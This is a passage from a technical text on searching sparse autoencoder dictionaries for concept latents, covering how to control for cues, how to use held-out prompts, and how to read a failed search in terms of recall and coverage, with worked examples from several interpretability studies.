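Another way to remove cues is to repeat the search on different kinds of example and keep only latents that work on all of them. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do I Know This Entity?* to find latents that track whether a model recognises a person or thing. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the cases in between.

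For each of the four types $t$, they calculated how often latent $i$ fired on the last token of unknown and known names, and took the worst result:

$$\text{score}_i = \min_t \left(p_{i,t}^{\text{unknown}} - p_{i,t}^{\text{known}}\right)$$

They chose the latent with the highest score, and reversed the subtraction to find a latent for known entities. A latent for film titles can't score well on this measure, because it can't distinguish known cities from unknown ones. They also excluded latents active on more than 2% of random tokens.

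Taking the minimum also screens out noise. Suppose a noise latent has a 5% chance of exceeding some score on one type. Among 16,384 such latents, about 820 would exceed it. If the four types give independent results, we would expect only about 0.1 to exceed it on all of them. But one bad set can eliminate a good latent. And if the autoencoder splits lying into separate latents for lies in sales, in court and in marriage, a minimum over the three settings would eliminate all of them.

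Taking the minimum across entity types doesn't remove cues common to all of them. The unknown-entity latent fired on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", while the known-entity latent fired on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The phrases in each pair differ in familiarity as well as in whether the model stores facts about them. Familiar phrases that don't name anything, such as proverbs, could help separate the two. Whatever the latents represent, they affect behaviour. Strengthening the unknown-entity latent made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question in a test on 100 unknown entities.

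### Held-out templates

If a latent looks selective on the prompts used to find it, part of its score may be due to chance. With ten prompts per set, the best of 16,384 noise latents has a Cohen's d of about 2, but its expected d on new prompts is zero.

In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) looked for latents that represent contradiction and paradox in Gemma 3 4B. The 85 prompts came from 17 seed cases, such as the barber who shaves everyone who doesn't shave himself, each with an original statement, three rewordings and a coherent control. Lee used the same prompts to choose two latents for each of four labels, such as "paradox" and "coherent", and to display their activity. Lee acknowledges this and calls the latents candidates rather than detectors.

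One candidate latent for paradox fired on 3 of the 32 paradox prompts (9%) and on none of the other 53 prompts. If a latent fired on three of the 85 prompts at random, all three would be paradoxes about 5% of the time, so some latents should look this selective by chance. The 32 prompts also come from only eight paradoxes. If the three prompts are rewordings of the same paradox, the latent might represent its subject matter, such as barbers in the barber paradox, rather than paradox in general.

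Lee tested linear classifiers more strictly by keeping each case and its rewordings on the same side of the train-test split. At the best layer, the classifiers distinguished coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Classifiers based on length or wording scored between 0.49 and 0.54. The same split would work for latents, which could be chosen on some cases and measured on the others.

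Held-out prompts built from the original templates can expose latents that scored well by chance, while prompts from new templates can also expose latents that respond to the original wording. Hardy and Padó set aside 20% of their pairs, but these cover the same 13 phenomena as the rest. Ferrando and colleagues went further and checked their latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the latents for unknown entities fired more often on these titles, and those for known entities fired less.

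New cases can still share a cue with the old ones. As the paper notes, every coherent statement in Lee's set is also a control, so anything typical of how the controls are written would appear on both sides of the split. A second writer who knows the concept but hasn't seen the original prompts is less likely to repeat the same writing habits.

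## What a failed search shows about the dictionary

A search with well-designed prompts may still find no latent for lying. Four of the five possible reasons for this concern the search rather than the dictionary, so the failure is strong evidence that the dictionary lacks such a latent only if the search would probably have found one that was there.

### From a miss to a probability

Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the search, that the dictionary contains the target latent, and let $r$ be the recall. If the latent is there, the search misses it with probability $1-r$. If it isn't, the search is certain to find nothing, provided the researcher never mistakes another latent for the target. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the dictionary contains the latent after a miss is

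$$\frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r) + (1-\pi)}$$

With an even prior, $\pi = 0.5$, this simplifies to $(1-r)/(2-r)$.

| Recall | After a miss, prior 50% | After a miss, prior 90% | After a miss, prior 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44% | 88% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 78% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 31% | 0.6% |

If a search has a recall of 0.2, a miss barely changes the researcher's opinion about whether the dictionary contains the latent. Low recall is realistic, since Gerlach's ranking by mean activation difference put about a third of the known relevant emotion latents in its top 50. If a search for a single latent had that recall, a miss would lower the chance that the dictionary contains it from 50% to 40%.

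Repeated searches help if they can fail independently. Each miss multiplies the odds that the dictionary contains the latent by $1-r$, where $r$ is the search's recall, so three independent misses at a recall of 0.6 reduce an even prior to 6%. Three batches of prompts about salesmen are not independent, because all three will miss a latent that responds only when the model itself is about to lie. The second search should change whatever could have made the first one miss, such as the setting, the token positions or the choice of negatives.

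### The London boroughs

The same reasoning applies to surveys of many concepts. In one such survey, Templeton and colleagues found latents for about 60% of London boroughs in their largest dictionary. They used short prompts ending in a name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and had the model label the five latents most active on the final token. A human rater then judged whether any label specifically indicated the concept.

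This search had no negative prompts, but its result also depends on recall. With no false finds,

$$\text{share found} = \text{coverage} \times \text{recall}$$

where coverage is the share of boroughs that have a latent. If recall was perfect, coverage is 60%. If recall was 0.8, coverage is 75%, and a borough the search didn't find still has a 37.5% chance of having a latent. If recall was 0.6, every borough has one. The survey alone can't distinguish these cases.

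Correcting for false finds would lower the coverage estimate. The rater would have rejected a label about mid-20th-century physicists as a match for Feynman, but would have narrowly accepted one that added "especially Richard Feynman". If the rater wrongly counted a latent as found for a tenth of the boroughs that have none, coverage at a recall of 0.8 would be 71% instead of 75%.

### Evidence that coverage is limited

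Templeton and colleagues also have good evidence that many latents really are missing. They counted how often the names of 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) appeared in text resembling the SAE's training data. Elements that appeared often almost always had a latent, while most of those that appeared rarely did not.

Concepts had an even chance of having a latent at a similar threshold frequency across the categories, and this threshold fell as the dictionaries grew. In each of the three dictionaries, it was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens). The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was slightly below one mention per 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens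 would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents to reach the threshold.

Poor recall could produce part of this pattern if latents for rare concepts have weaker activations or worse labels. But limited coverage would explain why the threshold follows dictionary size so closely, and it is hard to see how poor recall would. The near-complete results for common elements also suggest high recall for those concepts, because the share found can't exceed the recall. Recall may have been lower for the boroughs, because the frequency study used unambiguous single words, while some boroughs have names like "Barking and Dagenham", whose final token may activate latents for only part of the name.

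Synthetic data can separate coverage from recall completely, because researchers know every true feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on combinations of 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. The most common features were up to 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. They compared each true direction with the closest latent in the whole dictionary, so no search cutoff could exclude a match. Three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Yet all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, so accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary contains a particular concept.

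These percentages may not apply to language models, whose features are not random directions. But together with the results from Claude, they suggest that the prior should depend on how common the concept is. When a search fails to find a latent, a researcher should be more doubtful about the search if the concept is common, and about the dictionary if it is obscure.

### A null result from comparing related models

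In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report a failed search that is easy to overinterpret. They fine-tuned small language models to have harmless quirks, such as favouring Italian food or mentioning submarines in military contexts, and tested whether interpretability methods could reveal the quirks. Models trained to show a chosen behaviour for research are called model organisms.

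The SAE test used twelve fine-tuned versions of Gemma-3-1B and one public dictionary of 16,384 latents. Szablewski and colleagues ran each version and the original model on 50 prompts unrelated to the quirks. They took each latent's maximum activation over the tokens and ranked latents by how much the average of these maximums was higher in the fine-tuned version than in the original. They kept up to 150 latents and had a language model judge whether each latent's label was relevant to the quirk. The score was the share of active latents on the list that had a relevant label, averaged over the prompts.

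To estimate how high this score could be by chance, they applied the judge for each quirk to models trained to have the other quirk. They fitted a distribution to each quirk's control scores and used its 95th percentile as the noise floor. Only one of the twelve models exceeded its floor, a submarine model with a score of 0.062 against a floor of 0.057. The best Italian-food model scored 0.070 against a floor of 0.075. With a 95th-percentile floor, about 0.6 of the twelve models should exceed it by chance, so one success is no evidence of a signal. The floors are also imprecise, because each is based on only seven control scores.

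This measure could hardly have detected a single relevant latent. If all 150 latents on a list are active, one relevant latent adds less than 0.007 to the score, and it takes nine to reach 0.057. A submarine latent could rank first and the result would still be null. A researcher searching for one target latent should look at its rank rather than the share of relevant labels.

Szablewski and colleagues then ran the models on 20 prompts about the quirks' topics, such as military questions that didn't mention submarines, and counted only latents with labels about the quirk itself. All five submarine models now exceeded the floor. The dictionary therefore had submarine-related latents that were more active after fine-tuning, though they had barely shown up on the first set of prompts. They may have been inactive on those prompts. On average, the fine-tuned models in the study showed their quirks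 in only 0.14% of answers to unrelated prompts.

The Italian-food result is still ambiguous. Only one of the seven models exceeded the floor on the topical prompts, and it did so barely and on only one of two measures. The dictionary may lack suitable latents, or the quirk may have been too weak to find, since one of these models favoured Italian food in only 13.6% of its answers to food prompts.

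The null result on unrelated prompts matters to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for, because this comparison would probably not have revealed either quirk. The result doesn't show that the dictionary lacks the relevant latents, and for submarines the second test is good evidence that it has them. Szablewski and colleagues limit their conclusion to this dictionary, its public labels and models of this size.

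### Measuring recall with known latents

Researchers can estimate a search's recall by running it on concepts whose latents they already know. For the lying search, these might be latents for apologies, flattery or threats. Each concept gets the same number of prompts, prompt design, pooling, score and cutoff as the lying search. Evidence that a latent represents its concept has to come from outside the search, such as from the latent's behaviour on a separate labelled dataset. Otherwise, the test would include only latents that the search can find.

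The result should include the rank of each known latent, not just whether it made the list, so that readers can judge whether a longer list would have been worthwhile. If five known latents rank 2nd, 9th, 31st, 140th and 700th, recall is 60% with a cutoff of 50 and 80% with a cutoff of 200.

Testing a search on a small number of concepts gives only a rough estimate of its recall. If the search finds 16 of 20 known latents, the estimated recall is 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.58 to 0.92. With a 50% prior, the chance that the dictionary contains the target after a miss is 17%, but across the recall interval it ranges from 7% to 29%. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 0.95, the search would have to find 59 out of 59 known latents.

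Jiang and colleagues ran a related test of their firing-rate search. They compared film descriptions from different genres, and answers to the same questions written in different tones, so they knew what the main difference should be. GPT-5 scored the top five latents against the known difference, giving 1 point for the same concept, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones.

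These scores are encouraging, but they don't measure recall. A score of 0.75 could mean that three quarters of the results were exact matches, or that half were exact and half were only related. One match for an "organized" tone was a latent labelled as transitions between questions and answers in educational content. Jiang and colleagues also didn't first establish that the dictionary had a latent for each concept, so a low score could have reflected poor coverage.

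The dictionary that Jiang and colleagues used in their test has 65,536 latents, but only 61,521 came with descriptions. They suggest the gap may exist because Goodfire, which supplied the dictionary, removed many harmful features. A search for deception in such a dictionary could fail because the supplier removed the relevant features, and a recall test using harmless concepts would not reveal this.

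### Known latents may be the easy ones

Known latents were usually found by a search, often one much like the search being tested, so they are likely to fire strongly and have clear labels. Suppose half of all latents are easy to find, with a recall of 0.9, and half are hard, with a recall of 0.3. True recall is 0.6. But if researchers know only the latents that a similar search found, three quarters of those are easy, and the test gives a recall of 0.75. With an even prior, using that figure after a miss gives a 20% chance that the dictionary contains the target, while using the true recall gives 29%. If the target is one of the hard latents, the chance is 41%.

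Measured recall is therefore best treated as an upper estimate. One way to reduce the bias is to draw latents at random from the dictionary, work out what each represents from the texts that activate it, and have someone who hasn't seen those texts write the prompts. This includes latents that no search has found, but still excludes those nobody can interpret. It also helps to test on concepts similar to the target, because a search that reliably finds latents for cities may be much worse at finding one for lying, which has no fixed vocabulary.

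Synthetic data avoids the selection problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide a benchmark in *SynthSAEBench* with 16,384 known features, some correlated or arranged in hierarchies, and a record of when each is active. They recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents on it, because they expect real dictionaries to be smaller than the number of features in a language model. Even if every latent matched a different feature, the dictionary would cover only 25% of the features. A researcher could identify the features that have a latent, compare samples with and without each feature, and record the rank of its latent. This would measure recall for both easy and hard latents, but not the effects of wording or misleading labels.

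### Three claims of absence

A failed search shows only that it found nothing with one set of prompts, one score and one cutoff. Ma and colleagues tested only the top 100 latents for reasoning, and they limited their claim accordingly.

Concluding that a dictionary has no latent for a concept requires either a search with high recall or a test of every latent. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests every latent for image models, and counts a class of object as covered if any latent detects it with at least a chosen average precision. This avoids a rank cutoff but requires labelled data, and the result depends on the chosen precision threshold. The result also depends on whether a single latent must represent the concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) allows for concepts that are split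 across latents by looking for small groups of latents that together match a concept.

Even a correct claim that a latent is missing applies to only one dictionary. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. In SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents recurred across runs. A latent may therefore be missing by chance, so a second dictionary is worth searching. Chance is a less likely explanation for important concepts. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the latents that fail to recur are mostly rare, respond to surface forms and contribute little individually to the reconstruction.

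"The model does not represent the concept" is a much stronger claim, and a missing latent does not establish it. Claude could list all the boroughs, including those for which the search found no latent. A model can also represent a concept through a combination of latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York state would together identify New York City.

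The choice of training text can also leave a gap in the dictionary. The post *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* examines a small Qwen chat model with a known direction in its activations that controls whether it refuses a request. SAEs trained on web text couldn't rebuild this direction from a few interpretable latents, and their best refusal latent steered the model less well than the direction itself. SAEs trained on chat data did better at both. The model was the same throughout, so the web-text SAEs' failure did not show that it lacked a representation of refusal. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that an SAE's design matters too, because each type relies on assumptions about how a model encodes concepts and can miss concepts that don't fit them.

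Evidence about the model has to come from its behaviour or its full activation vectors. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* that classifiers trained on the full vectors were better than SAE latents at detecting whether a question is answerable. When such a classifier succeeds on varied, well-controlled examples, the model must carry some information about the concept, whatever the dictionary contains. When it fails, the model may still encode the concept at another layer or in a form a linear classifier can't read. Researchers can measure the classifier's recall in the same way as the search's, by training it on concepts the model demonstrably uses.
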